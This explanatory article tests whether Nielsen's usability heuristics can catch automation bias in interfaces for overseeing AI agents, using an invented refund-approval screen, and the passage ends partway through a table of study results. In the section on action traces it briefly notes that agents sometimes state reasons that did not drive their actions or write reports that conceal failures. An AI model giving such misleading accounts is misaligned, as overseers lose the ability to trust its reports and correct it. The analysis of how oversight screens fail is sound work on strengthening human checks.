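# Can Nielsen's heuristic evaluation detect automation bias in interfaces for overseeing AI agents?

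## Heuristic evaluation, automation bias and the screens where people check AI agents

Heuristic evaluation is a method for finding faults in a user interface. A few people inspect the interface separately, compare it with a short list of general design principles, and pool the problems they find. Usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich introduced it in 1990. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

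An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. Agents make mistakes, and some are expensive or impossible to undo, so many products have a person oversee the agent. The overseer sees on a screen what the agent proposes or has done, and can stop it. An overseer who accepts everything provides no protection. A design team would like to know before release whether its screen encourages people to do this, and heuristic evaluation is one of the cheapest checks available.

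### Where the ten heuristics came from

In the late 1980s, the large collections of interface design guidelines held about a thousand rules, and developers found them intimidating. Testing with real users was also rare. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, cite a survey in which only 6% of Danish companies with software projects asked people to think aloud while using a product, and none used any other empirical or formal method. They proposed a list of just nine principles, which a teacher could present in a single lecture.

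Nielsen (2024), in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, recalls drawing up the first version of the list with Molich in 1989 to grade students' exercises in a course on user interfaces, and admits that it was a matter of opinion. The two researchers then tried heuristic evaluation on four small systems: a Danish videotex service, an invented telephone directory, a bank's telephone line for account information and a telephone line for bus routes. Single evaluators did rather badly, but they missed different problems, so the pooled findings of several people were much better than one person's.

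Nielsen (1994), in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics*, gave the principles a stronger empirical basis. He took 101 principles from seven published sets and rated how well each one explained each of 249 usability problems from 11 earlier projects. The scale ran from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and the exercise produced 25,149 ratings. He then looked for a few underlying themes using factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups items whose scores rise and fall together.

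The seven strongest factors accounted for only 30% of the variance in the ratings, and reaching 90% would have taken 53 factors. Nielsen kept these seven and added two principles, on error messages and on simple design, that explained many problems in a separate count, which brought the total to nine. The tenth heuristic on the current list, "Help and documentation", does not appear in the 1994 paper, although Nielsen (2023), in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*, dates the whole list to 1994 and describes it as unchanged since.

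A statistical summary of recorded problems can reflect only the kinds of problem that somebody recorded. Seven of the eleven projects had used heuristic evaluation and the other four had used user testing, and the products came from a telephone company's software. If nobody in those projects logged "the user accepted a wrong suggestion" as a usability problem, no factor for automation bias could have emerged. Nielsen said that the new heuristics explained known problems very well, but that their power to find new ones was still an open question.

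Condensed from Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a poster from the consultancy that Nielsen co-founded, the ten are:

1. Visibility of system status: people can tell what is going on, because feedback is prompt and suitable.
2. Match between system and the real world: the words and concepts are ones that users already know.
3. User control and freedom: a person who does something by mistake has a clearly marked way out.
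4. Consistency and standards: the same word or action always means the same thing, and the usual conventions of the platform hold.
5. Error prevention: the design keeps mistakes from happening, which is better than reporting them well.
6. Recognition rather than recall: options and information stay in view, so that nobody has to remember them.
7. Flexibility and efficiency of use: shortcuts let experienced users work faster.
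8. Aesthetic and minimalist design: the screen holds nothing irrelevant, since every extra item competes with the items that matter.
9. Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors: error messages use plain language, identify the problem and suggest a remedy.
10. Help and documentation: the design ideally needs no explanation, but instructions exist where people need them.

"Heuristic" here means a rule of thumb for designers. Psychologists also use the word for the mental shortcuts people take when they judge something quickly, such as treating fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Those shortcuts partly explain automation bias, but they are unrelated to Nielsen's list.

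### How an inspection runs

In the procedure Nielsen describes in *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, each evaluator works alone, usually for one or two hours, and goes through the interface at least twice. The first pass gives a feel for the flow of the interaction and the scope of the system. On the second, the evaluator compares individual elements with the heuristics. The evaluator lists each problem separately and names the heuristic it violates; it isn't enough to say that one dislikes something. An observer may take notes and, unlike an experimenter in a user test, may answer questions about the subject matter.

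The evaluators may talk to one another only after all of them have finished, and someone then merges their reports into a single list. Nielsen and Molich explain that people who inspect a design together are likely to influence each other towards a single view of it, and that pooling findings is worthwhile because they vary.

The usual recommendation is three to five evaluators, since one person typically finds only about a third of the problems. Nielsen also supports this number with a sample project in which an evaluation costs $4,000 plus $600 per evaluator, and each problem found is worth $15,000. The ratio of benefit to cost is highest with four evaluators. Many teams use fewer. Nielsen's survey in *Getting Usability Used* received 42 replies from people who had taken a course on inspection methods. Among those who used heuristic evaluation, 35% had three to five evaluators, 38% had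 two and 15% had only one.

The team can then rate each problem for severity. Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout*, adapted from Nielsen Norman Group's instructions, gives the scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not a usability problem |
| 1 | Cosmetic; fix it if there is time to spare |
| 2 | Minor; low priority |
| 3 | Major; high priority |
| 4 | Catastrophe; fix it before release |

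The rating depends on how common the problem is (frequency), how hard it is for users to overcome when it occurs (impact), and whether it keeps bothering them once they know about it (persistence). The handout has no formula for combining the three, so the rating is a matter of judgement.

Heuristic evaluation depends on the evaluators' judgement. Nielsen (1995), in *Usability Inspection Methods*, classes inspection as an informal way of evaluating an interface, based on rules of thumb and the evaluators' experience, and recommends combining it with tests on real users because each approach finds problems that the other misses. Nielsen also allows evaluators to go beyond the ten heuristics and apply any other usability principle that comes to mind, and suggests writing supplementary heuristics for particular classes of product. An evaluator who has read about automation bias might therefore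 report a risk of it even though no heuristic names it. That finding would depend mainly on the evaluator's own knowledge, which another team might not have. Nielsen and Molich list this among the method's weaknesses, saying it is "biased by the current mindset of the evaluators".

The evaluators also do not perform a real task with the system, which is usually an advantage because it lets them inspect a design that exists only on paper. But it means that they look at an approval screen in a way its overseers seldom will. An evaluator spends an hour or more looking for faults in the screen, while an overseer may be seeing it for the two-hundredth time that week, with other work waiting.

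### Automation bias

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe automation bias as people accepting a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. In this position paper, they argue from earlier research that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act includes vigilance about automation bias in its provisions on human oversight.

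Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. One type, the commission error, is following a wrong recommendation or approving a wrong action. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices proposes a payment to a bank account that differs from the one on file for that supplier. Both account numbers are on the screen, but the overseer presses "approve" without comparing them, and the money goes to the wrong account.

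An overseer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not point it out. Suppose the same agent marks suspicious invoices for human attention but fails to mark a duplicate. The overseer has the complete list open but reads only the marked invoices, so the company pays twice. The overseer took the absence of a warning as evidence that there was nothing to find, rather than following bad advice.

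Both examples depend on the overseer having had the information needed to catch the mistake. If the screen had shown only the supplier's name and the amount, even a careful person could not have noticed the wrong account number. The problem would then have been missing information rather than automation bias, and the remedy would be to put the number on the screen. Both problems can occur at once, and nobody can tell from an accepted error in a company's records alone which one was to blame.

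Justified trust is harder to separate from automation bias, because it too involves skipping checks. It helps to write down when a check is worth making. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the fault, L the loss if the action goes through, and c the cost of the check. On a simple expected-cost view, checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose an agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, and a wrong payment loses the whole sum. A check always reveals the error and costs $1 of the overseer's time. Approving a $5,000 payment without checking it then carries an expected loss of $5, so the check is worth making. For a $200 payment the expected loss is 20 cents, so skipping the check is reasonable. An overseer who has good evidence about the agent's error rate and skips a check only when it would cost more than the expected loss isn't biased, even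 though a wrong payment will occasionally get through.

This makes automation bias hard to measure. Researchers usually measure it by over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of automated output that is wrong. They can count over-reliance, but to read it as a sign of bias, they also have to know that the overseer had the relevant information and that checking was worth the effort.

Several related effects can produce the same behaviour. Anchoring, as Mitchell and colleagues use the term, makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Habituation makes people pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times. A closely related complaint about agents is "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues connect these effects with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick,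 automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions favour the quick kind, and people do not easily switch in the middle of a task. The theory plausibly explains why an overseer who can check may not do so, but it doesn't predict how often this will happen on any particular screen.

### What the overseer sees

Oversight interfaces for agents take four main forms, and a single product may combine them. In many products the overseer is also the user who gave the agent its task. Mitchell and colleagues stress that this person has to both pursue a goal with the agent's help and judge whether each step towards it is safe.

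The approval prompt is the simplest form. The agent stops before an action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and the screen shows buttons to allow or refuse it. The overseer can prevent the harm entirely if the prompt contains enough information to judge the action and the overseer reads it. Commission errors are the obvious danger, but omission errors are also possible, because only actions chosen in advance bring up a prompt and the overseer may assume that all others are harmless.

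In plan review, the agent sets out the steps it intends to take, and the overseer approves or edits them before work begins. One considered decision can replace dozens of small ones, which ought to reduce fatigue. But a plan describes only the agent's intentions. A later step may depart from the plan, or may follow it and still go wrong because of something the agent encounters while working. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would go on to do.

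In live monitoring, the overseer watches the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong, with no fixed moment of decision. The display may include the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them and its exchanges with other software components. Watching in real time can expose a mistake before later steps build on it. But the material is dense and arrives quickly, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that users often can't keep up with it. The overseer can also let a wrong action through by doing nothing, whereas an approval prompt requires at least a click.

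The last form is review of a finished action trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. In a common variant for programming, the agent completes a unit of work and the overseer sees all the changes together, marked against the earlier version. Mitchell and colleagues favour such batches because they allow a reviewer to judge related actions as a whole. This review comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, though it can prevent the next one. The trace may also be misleading, because agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions or write reports that conceal a failure. An overseer who reads only the agent's summary is therefore checking the work against the agent's own description of it. Comparing the summary with the raw log of actions would expose the difference, but it would require much more reading.

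### A fault that hinders nobody

Heuristic evaluation is a method for finding usability problems, and the standard definitions of a usability problem refer to trouble for the user. Nielsen and Molich count a feature of a design as a problem if it "could be expected to bother some users" during reasonable use. In the 1994 analysis, Nielsen classed a problem as serious if it was likely to cause major delays or prevent users from completing their task.

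Suppose an overseer approves forty payments in two minutes, one of them to the wrong account. The overseer completes the task without delay, and nothing on the screen bothers them. The severity scale helps little here, because two of its three considerations are how hard a problem is for users to overcome and whether it keeps bothering them, and this overseer does not know there is a problem. An evaluator who goes by these definitions could fairly call the screen a success.

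The definitions vary slightly, and one could cover automation bias. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) counts a problem as major if it has serious potential for confusing users "or causing them to use the system erroneously". Approving a payment to the wrong account is surely an erroneous use of an approval screen. But an evaluator must connect the error to something in the design, and in a clear case of automation bias, the account numbers are visible, the wording is plain and both buttons work.

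The same 1992 paper includes a precursor of the approval prompt. A caller uses a bank's telephone system to move $1,000 from savings to checking. The system reads the transfer back and asks the caller to press one to confirm or zero to cancel. Nielsen lists sixteen usability problems in the dialogue, and at least five concern this message. For example, it uses an unfamiliar name for the checking account and reads out a ten-digit number where "your savings account" would do. Nielsen writes that better wording would increase the user's confidence that the system had the right account. It would also help a caller who was listening to catch a mistake. None of the sixteen problems concerns a caller who presses one without listening. This omission may have been minor in 1992, when callers were confirming transfers they had just chosen. An agent's overseer, however, is confirming a transfer that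 the agent chose, and can easily do so without comparing it with anything.

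## The ten heuristics applied to one approval screen

In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle returned goods. Every afternoon the agent proposes a batch of refunds, and a customer service employee approves or rejects it. Today's screen reads "Send 41 refunds, total 3,180 euros" and, underneath, "All checked against policy". It has three buttons (Approve, Approve all similar and Reject) and a small link to the details. Approve is highlighted, and the Enter key triggers it.

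One refund, 1,900 euros for a laptop, is wrong because the customer has not sent the laptop back, and the shop's policy is to refund goods only after they reach the warehouse. The other 40 refunds average 32 euros and total 1,280 euros. The customer had printed a return label, and the agent mistook the record of this for a record of the laptop's arrival. The details page lists the refunds by order number, each with an amount and a code for the state of the return. The employee knows both codes, RCV for "received" and LBL for "label issued". The laptop's line has LBL, and the other 40 have RCV.

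So the overseer has the information needed to catch the mistake. Suppose a careful reading of the list would reveal it and takes two minutes, or about one euro of the employee's time. On the expected-cost view, the check is worth making unless fewer than one batch in 1,900 contains an error of this size, and few shops could have good enough evidence that an agent errs so rarely. The first screen also contains a clue, because 41 refunds at the usual 32 euros each would come to 1,312 euros, less than half the total shown. An employee who approves without opening the details has probably made a commission error, and skipping the check would be hard to defend as a sensible way to save time.

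The evaluators see the screen before any of this happens. Their report would be the same whether an employee later read the list and rejected the batch or pressed Approve after three seconds, because the heuristics cover the screen's design, not whether the employee reads the list. Mitchell and colleagues discuss monitoring that treats the quality of oversight as a measurable property of how people and AI interact, but an inspection doesn't measure that interaction.

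According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. If some interfaces encourage it more than others, an evaluator might recognise the features responsible. A fairer test of each heuristic is therefore whether it would lead an evaluator to such a feature, and whether the obvious repair would make the overseer more likely to check. No evaluator has inspected the refund screen and no overseer has used it, so the verdicts on it are analysis, not experimental findings.

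### 1. Visibility of system status

*Ten Usability Heuristics* says that the system should "always keep users informed about what is going on". An evaluator would probably complain that "All checked against policy" on the refund screen leaves it unclear who did the checking and what they compared, and that nothing indicates whether the money has left the account after the employee presses Approve. The shop could respond with "The agent compared 41 refunds with the returns policy at 14:05" and a progress message. Both would improve the screen, but an employee who never looks at the list would see the same messages as one who checks it.

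The best argument for this heuristic is that the missing laptop is part of "what is going on", and the employee has to follow a link to learn of it. Nielsen's 1994 analysis gives this reading some support. One of the older principles behind the factor he named "visibility of system status" was a question about which incorrect inferences users are most likely to make. It was only weakly associated with the factor, with a loading of 0.27 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.81 for the principle of keeping the user informed. Nielsen listed nothing below 0.25. The final wording omits the question, which is a pity, because it would direct an evaluator to the problem with "All checked against policy". A reader could easily infer that somebody had confirmed that the goods arrived.

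An evaluator who took this route would report hidden evidence and a misleading summary, which both make checking harder. The heuristic gives no grounds to report that the employee trusts the agent too much. If anything, it treats trust as a benefit. In *10 Usability Heuristics for User Interface Design* (1994, updated 2020), Nielsen writes that predictable interactions "create trust in the product". That is reasonable for a shop's website, but on an approval screen the employee may trust the agent more than its record justifies.

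### 2. Match between system and the real world

An evaluator would easily catch the codes RCV and LBL, since the heuristic calls for words that users know. The employee knows them, but a new colleague would not. The label "Approve all similar" is worse because it doesn't specify what counts as similar. In this invented product, the button approves today's batch and also lets the agent send later refunds of the same type without asking. An evaluator could not tell that from the label and would rightly rate the problem as serious.

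Replacing LBL with "not yet received" would make the wrong line much easier to spot, but only for someone who opens the list and reads it. The most misleading sentence on the screen, "All checked against policy", passes the test because it is in plain language.

The heuristic also requires information to appear in "a natural and logical order", and this part could help more. A bookkeeper going through refunds by hand might well start with the largest. The details page sorts by order number, so the laptop could be on line 27. An evaluator who knew how bookkeepers work could ask the shop to sort by amount, which would put the 1,900-euro refund at the top of the list.

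Such a finding depends on who does the inspection. In Nielsen's 1992 study of the telephone bank, the average usability specialist found 41% of the problems, and the average "double" specialist, who also had experience of telephone systems, found 60%. Someone who knew both usability and the supervision of automated systems might do similarly well on an approval screen, but that result would be partly due to the evaluator's expertise and not the heuristic.

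### 3. User control and freedom

Reject provides the "emergency exit" that this heuristic requires, but it applies only to the whole batch. A hurried evaluator would miss this limitation and pass the screen. An employee who spots the laptop has to reject 40 correct refunds along with it, and 40 customers then wait for their money. This gives the employee a reason not to object, which is a fault in an oversight interface. A more careful evaluator might recommend a tick box for each refund, and perhaps a ten-minute delay before the bank receives the instructions, so that the employee can undo an approval.

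These repairs help an employee who has noticed a problem, but one who approves without reading has no wish to leave the screen and no reason to undo anything. Nielsen described the factor behind this heuristic as minimising the extent to which a system traps the user in a state with no escape, and approving without reading does not trap the employee.

At best, the delay could still prevent the loss if a colleague or a nightly accounting check looked at the batch in time, but then someone other than the overseer would be doing the checking. Evaluators also might not report even the missing tick boxes. In the 1992 data, three evaluators together found an average of 63% of all problems but only 40% of those concerning clearly marked exits.

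### 4. Consistency and standards

Today's prompt has the same layout, wording and buttons as yesterday's. An evaluator would list this consistency as a strength, or at most complain that another part of the product uses "Confirm" instead of "Approve".

This sameness encourages habituation in the overseer, because a batch with a 1,900-euro mistake looks just like the two hundred correct batches before it. A repair that made every approval prompt in the product uniform would add to the repetition.

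None of the eight principles listed for Nielsen's consistency factor calls for making different cases look different. The ones that weighed most heavily were to express the same thing in the same way, to make the same things look the same and to keep commands uniform. A defender of the heuristic could argue that if the same things should look the same, then different things should presumably look different. Showing a batch that contains one very large refund for goods that have not arrived in the same way as a batch of small routine refunds would then be a kind of inconsistency. This is a good argument, and a designer who accepted it would build a better screen, but it goes beyond what Nielsen put into the heuristic.

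The evaluator would also have to see a refund that differs from the others, but whoever invents 41 sample refunds for a prototype may not think to make one of them wrong.

### 5. Error prevention

Error prevention is arguably the heuristic that best covers the failure, but its wording also creates the most difficulty. Nielsen advises designers to "eliminate error-prone conditions or check for them", and to offer users a confirmation option before they commit to an action. The refund screen is a confirmation option, so an evaluator who takes the text literally could conclude that the shop already follows the heuristic.

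Evaluators would still criticize the highlighted Approve button, because an employee typing in another window when the prompt appears could press Enter and send 3,180 euros by accident. In its guidance on confirmation messages, Microsoft recommends making significant mistakes "difficult to do accidentally", for example by keeping destructive commands apart from others or requiring several actions. The shop might remove the default, move the buttons apart or make the employee type the total.

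Such measures are meant mainly to prevent slips, or unintended actions. The employee who approves the batch unread intends to approve it, but mistakenly believes that all 41 refunds are correct. If the software asks "Are you sure?", the employee will probably say yes because of the same belief. Typing "3180" might slow the employee down enough to wonder about the total, but people can also copy a number without thinking about it.

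An evaluator could take the instruction to eliminate error-prone conditions further and recommend that the software hold any refund whose return has no RCV code. This would stop the laptop refund whatever the employee did, and it may be the most valuable recommendation an inspection of this screen could produce. It would protect the shop's money from this error, but it wouldn't change the employee's habits. If the agent had instead sent a refund for a returned laptop to the wrong customer, the code would read RCV and the software would let the payment through. The employee might even check less than before, because the statement "All checked against policy" would have a better basis.

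A separate prompt for any refund above, say, 500 euros comes closer to addressing the overseer's problem. It would show the laptop refund apart from the others, and employees might keep reading such prompts because they would be rare. An evaluator could reasonably get this idea from "check for them and present a confirmation", but could just as reasonably suggest a second confirmation for every batch, which would add another screen to click through.

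### 6. Recognition rather than recall

An evaluator applying "recognition rather than recall" would object to the details link because it puts the employee's evidence on another page. If the total and the buttons disappear when the details open, the evaluator would also report that the employee has to remember the total. Putting the details on the approval screen solves both problems.

A less obvious but more useful finding would be that the employee has to remember what a normal batch costs to see that 3,180 euros is too much. A line such as "Yesterday: 38 refunds, 1,216 euros" would let the employee compare the totals instead. It is one of the few additions the ten heuristics might suggest for this screen that could arouse suspicion in someone who had not planned to check.

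Nielsen distinguished recognition rather than recall from the first heuristic, visibility of system status, by saying that visibility mostly concerns what is happening in the system, while recognition mostly concerns the user's future options. The refund screen displays its options clearly. Yesterday's total is not an option, so an evaluator would notice that it is missing only after imagining someone trying to judge whether today's total is plausible. The heuristic can therefore expose a serious obstacle to checking, but an employee who skips the check and presses the familiar button does not violate it, because they recognised the screen easily.

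### 7. Flexibility and efficiency of use

Under this heading, an evaluator would probably praise "Approve all similar" as a shortcut for experienced staff, once its label was clear. Nielsen recommends accelerators and letting users "tailor frequent actions". If the shop's employees approve 199 batches out of 200, approving is the frequent action. Speeding it up might mean a keyboard shortcut, a button that covers the whole week or a setting that stops the prompts altogether.

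Approving refunds without reading them does not violate this heuristic. Measured by time per batch, it is the most efficient way to use the screen. In 1994, Nielsen found that the shortcuts principle tended to explain minor usability problems, but he kept it because shortcuts matter for expert users' performance. For an expert overseer, however, catching wrong refunds matters more than approving correct ones quickly.

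Not every refund deserves the same attention. A minute spent reviewing the laptop refund protects about 59 times as much money as a minute spent on one of the others, so approving the small ones in bulk may be sensible. The danger is that "Approve all similar" also approves the laptop refund and future refunds.

The case for the heuristic depends on reading "efficiency" as efficiency in checking. In *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, Nielsen (2026) calls verification a hidden burden of delegating work to agents, and suggests ranking changes by risk and auditing a sample instead of reviewing everything. On the refund screen, a ranked list with the laptop at the top and a shortcut to it would be a very good accelerator. But the evaluator first has to decide that the user's task is to find wrong refunds, even though the screen presents the task as sending refunds.

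### 8. Aesthetic and minimalist design

The refund screen has two lines of text, three buttons and a link, and an evaluator would approve of its simplicity. If the screen showed all 41 refunds, an evaluator could reasonably recommend moving the list behind a link, which is where it is now. The minimalist design heuristic warns against information that is "irrelevant or rarely needed", and the list is rarely needed if reviewers need it only when it contains an error.

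The words "rarely needed" cause the difficulty. When an agent is usually right, the employee rarely needs evidence against its proposals. That evidence matters only when the agent is wrong, and the employee doesn't know when that is.

Nielsen's reason for the principle, that extra information competes with what is relevant, could support the opposite design. The relevant item on this screen is the laptop, and the extra information is the other 40 refunds, which average 32 euros. A minimalist design could combine those 40 into a single line and keep "Largest refund: 1,900 euros, laptop, not yet received" in full view. It would be shorter than the list and more informative than the summary. Minimalism therefore pushes the design the wrong way when the evaluator judges relevance by how often people use a piece of information, but it can help when the evaluator judges relevance by how much money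 depends on it.

In *18 Predictions for 2026*, Nielsen (2026) warns of "review fatigue", in which people approve an agent's actions without true oversight because auditing them would take more time than the agent saves. But he also challenges designers to condense an agent's fifty steps of reasoning into "a single, glanceable confidence check". The refund screen's "All checked against policy" is very nearly that. Such a signal would help if it showed low confidence whenever the agent was likely to be wrong, but here the agent has misread a record and has no uncertainty to report. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) adds that full details should be available on request, "but only on request", and the refund screen follows this advice as well.

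### 9. Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors

The refund screen has no error message, so an evaluator has almost nothing to inspect under this heuristic. The evaluator might enter an invalid account number to trigger a message, then criticise it. Improving that message would be useful, but it has no bearing on the laptop.

Overseers seem to miss silent errors much more often than visible ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working with a coding agent often missed silent defects while feeling confident, but readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed. This heuristic improves the messages that accompany visible failures, but the laptop refund is a silent failure.

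An evaluator could read the word "recognize" in the heuristic's title broadly. An approval screen arguably ought to help people recognise the agent's errors as well as their own, and a yellow mark next to the LBL code would do so. But someone has to write the rule that produces the mark, so this is the same remedy as the software check under error prevention. It also adds a new risk that reviewers will make omission errors on refunds that have no mark.

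### 10. Help and documentation

The evaluator would report that the screen offers no help. The easiest fix is to add a link to the returns policy and a sentence such as "The agent can make mistakes. Please check before approving." The shop could then consider the problem solved. The warning would be true, but it would be the same for correct and incorrect batches. It would also make it easier to blame the employee for the lost 1,900 euros.

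A disclaimer is not enough to satisfy this heuristic, because help should focus on the user's task and "list concrete steps to be carried out". Here the steps might be to look at the largest refund, find its return in the list and check that the warehouse has the goods. With these instructions next to the list, a new employee could learn a sensible routine. But someone who has already approved two hundred batches is unlikely to read instructions for a task that feels finished. If that person approves a batch without reading it, the screen still satisfies the heuristic, because the help is available whether or not anyone uses it.

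### After the repairs

Suppose the shop fixes every problem that an ordinary inspection would probably find. The new screen shows what the agent compared and when. The list is visible, with "received" and "label issued only" in place of the codes. Each refund has a tick box, no button is highlighted, and employees have ten minutes to undo an approval. "Approve all similar" now reads "Approve these and future refunds". The screen has a help panel, and its prompt matches the product's other prompts.

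This screen is much better for an employee who wants to check. Reading the list might take one minute instead of two, which makes the check worth doing at half the error rate needed before. But the laptop is still on line 27, and the largest button still approves everything.

The chance of catching the wrong refund is a × d, where a is the chance that the employee looks at the list and d is the chance that a look reveals the wrong refund. Suppose that with the old screen 10% of employees look, and that a quick look succeeds 70% of the time because LBL is easy to skim over. The catch rate is then 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. If plainer words raise d to 95% and a does not change, the catch rate rises to 9.5%, and the wrong refund still passes more than nine times in ten. If the polished screen also seems more trustworthy or quicker to deal with, and only 7% of employees look, the catch rate is about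 6.7%, slightly lower than before the repairs.

These percentages are invented, and a might not stay low, since putting the list in front of people might lead more of them to read it. The shop can't tell from the inspection whether that would happen. Most of the likely findings concern d, the ease of seeing a problem once one looks, while automation bias works mainly through a. Nielsen acknowledges that heuristic evaluation has no systematic way to assess the probable quality of a redesign. A second inspection would presumably find fewer violations on the new screen, and the shop could easily mistake this for evidence of better oversight.

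Sorting by amount, adding a separate prompt for large refunds, showing yesterday's total, or replacing the summary with one line about the largest refund would probably have more effect on *a*. Each of these repairs came from a sympathetic reading of a heuristic by someone already worried about unread approvals.

### Filing over-reliance under error prevention

A defender of heuristic evaluation could reply that skilled evaluators apply the ten heuristics flexibly. Sending 1,900 euros to a customer who still has the laptop is an error, and the design should prevent it. So the evaluator writes "The screen invites approval without reading", files it under error prevention and gives it the highest severity rating. If that heuristic doesn't fit, the evaluator can add another, as Nielsen allows.

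This is procedurally correct, since evaluators can report the finding under the method, and including it makes the report more useful. But the heuristic may not have helped them identify the problem.

Nielsen's 1994 rating scale is a rough way to judge how well a heuristic explains a problem. He counted a problem as explained if the heuristic scored at least 3 out of 5, which meant that it explained "a major part of the problem". A score of 2 meant that it explained a small part and left major aspects unexplained. Error prevention explains why the lost 1,900 euros matters, but it hardly explains why the employee stopped reading, which has to do with a long run of correct batches, a reassuring summary and a prompt that never changes. A score of 2 seems fair, though a generous judge might give it 3. Nielsen warned against relying on fine distinctions in these ratings, so the scale does not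 settle whether error prevention explains the problem.

A stronger objection is that people can press any approval button without reading, so an evaluator could make the same complaint about every approval screen. The shop could have worked out without an inspection that over-reliance is possible. To be useful, the finding has to distinguish screens where most people check before approving from screens where few do. That requires some knowledge of how overseers behave, which an evaluator cannot get from studying the design.

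Stretching error prevention to cover unwarranted trust would also make it harder to apply. Error prevention problems were already among the harder ones to find in Nielsen's 1992 data. A single evaluator found 25% of them and three evaluators together found 54%, against 35% and 63% for problems of all kinds. Nielsen suggested compensating by studying users' errors more closely, which means observing users. In *UX Roundup*, he recommends one concern per rule and argues that a rule fails its own usability test if trained evaluators can't apply it consistently. He cites a study by Nikolaos Avouris and Christos Sintoris in which a panel of language models classified design guidelines by the human capacity each one serves. Agreement was higher for Nielsen's heuristics (0.794, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for a newer set of guidelines for AI products (0.532). This evidence is indirect because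 the raters were not people inspecting a screen, and Nielsen notes that the human checks on them were limited. Still, a version of error prevention that covered accidental clicks, risky defaults, invalid data and unwarranted trust would lose some of the clarity he values in the list.

The finding would also conflict with others in the same report. An evaluator applying the error prevention heuristic might ask the shop to slow the employee down, while a colleague applying the efficiency heuristic asks for a faster way to approve refunds. The method provides severity ratings for both problems but no rule for choosing between them, and a team under pressure to process more refunds will find it easy to prefer the faster approval.

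Adding a heuristic avoids some of these difficulties. A shop might add one such as "The screen draws attention to the actions that are most likely to be wrong or would cost the most." An evaluator could apply this to the refund screen and would immediately see that the screen fails. Nielsen describes one way to develop such heuristics, which is to test existing products of the same kind with users and derive principles from the problems found. A shop that used this method would have to observe users over-relying on the agent before it could write a heuristic to detect the problem.

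For AI products, Nielsen now recommends, also in *UX Roundup*, continuing with heuristic evaluation and adding a "communication pass" that checks whether the system explains itself, shows its uncertainty and lets users override it. On the refund screen, the first check would reveal that "All checked against policy" explains nothing. The second might lead to a confidence score, which would be high because the agent has not detected its mistake. The Reject option satisfies the third. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) goes further and proposes a separate list that includes automation's undue influence on people's judgement, arguing that traditional usability heuristics focus mainly on surface-level interaction.

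With additions like these, heuristic evaluation could plausibly identify screens where over-reliance is a danger. None of the original ten heuristics covers whether the overseer checks the agent's work. The ten verdicts for the refund screen follow.

| Heuristic | Likely report on the refund screen | Does an unread approval break it? | Strongest case that it could catch the problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
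| 1. Visibility of system status | Vague summary; no progress message | No; the feedback is the same either way | The missing laptop is part of the system's status | Exposes hidden evidence, not the failure to check |
| 2. Match between system and the real world | Codes; unclear meaning of "similar" | No; plain words can go unread | A natural order would put the largest refund first | Exposes jargon and poor order, not the failure to check |
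| 3. User control and freedom | No way to reject one refund; no undo | No; the overseer has no wish to leave | A delay gives someone else time to look | Largely satisfied by Reject; can expose the cost of objecting |
| 4. Consistency and standards | Praise for uniform prompts | No | Unlike batches should look unlike | Can push the wrong way by rewarding sameness |
| 5. Error prevention | Approve is the default | No; the overseer meant to approve | Software holds doubtful refunds; large ones get their own prompt | Exposes risky defaults; the best of the ten, but aimed mainly at slips |
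| 6. Recognition rather than recall | Evidence is on another page | No; visible evidence can go unread | Yesterday's total would make today's look odd | Exposes reliance on memory, not the failure to check |
| 7. Flexibility and efficiency of use | Praise for bulk approval; requests for more shortcuts | No; it is the fastest way to finish | Shortcuts could speed up checking instead | Can push the wrong way by rewarding quick approval |
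| 8. Aesthetic and minimalist design | Praise for the short screen | No | Folding away small refunds would leave the laptop in view | Can push the wrong way if "rarely needed" evidence goes |
| 9. Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors | Nothing, or comments on unrelated messages | No; nobody knows of an error | The screen should mark the agent's likely errors | Satisfied by the absence of any known error |
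| 10. Help and documentation | No help or link to the policy | No; unread help still counts as help | Concrete steps for checking a batch | Easily satisfied by a disclaimer |

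## Studies comparing heuristic evaluation with user testing

The judgments about the refund screen come from a close reading of the heuristics, and real evaluators might do better or worse than that reading predicts. Researchers have measured how well inspection works, mostly between 1990 and 2004, by counting how many of an interface's problems evaluators find. These counts help a team decide how many evaluators to hire. Their relevance to automation bias depends on how each study decided what counted as a problem.

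### How many problems one evaluator finds

Nielsen and Molich ran their four experiments in much the same way. Each evaluator received a design and wrote a report on its usability problems. The researchers scored the report against a list of known problems and gave credit even for an incomplete description. Nielsen's 1992 study of the telephone bank included novices, specialists and double specialists. The novices were computer science students with no training in interface design, and the specialists had graduate degrees or several years of work in usability.

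| System | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share found by one evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videotex service | 37 students | 52 | 51% |
| Invented telephone directory | 77 readers of a computer magazine | 30 | 38% |
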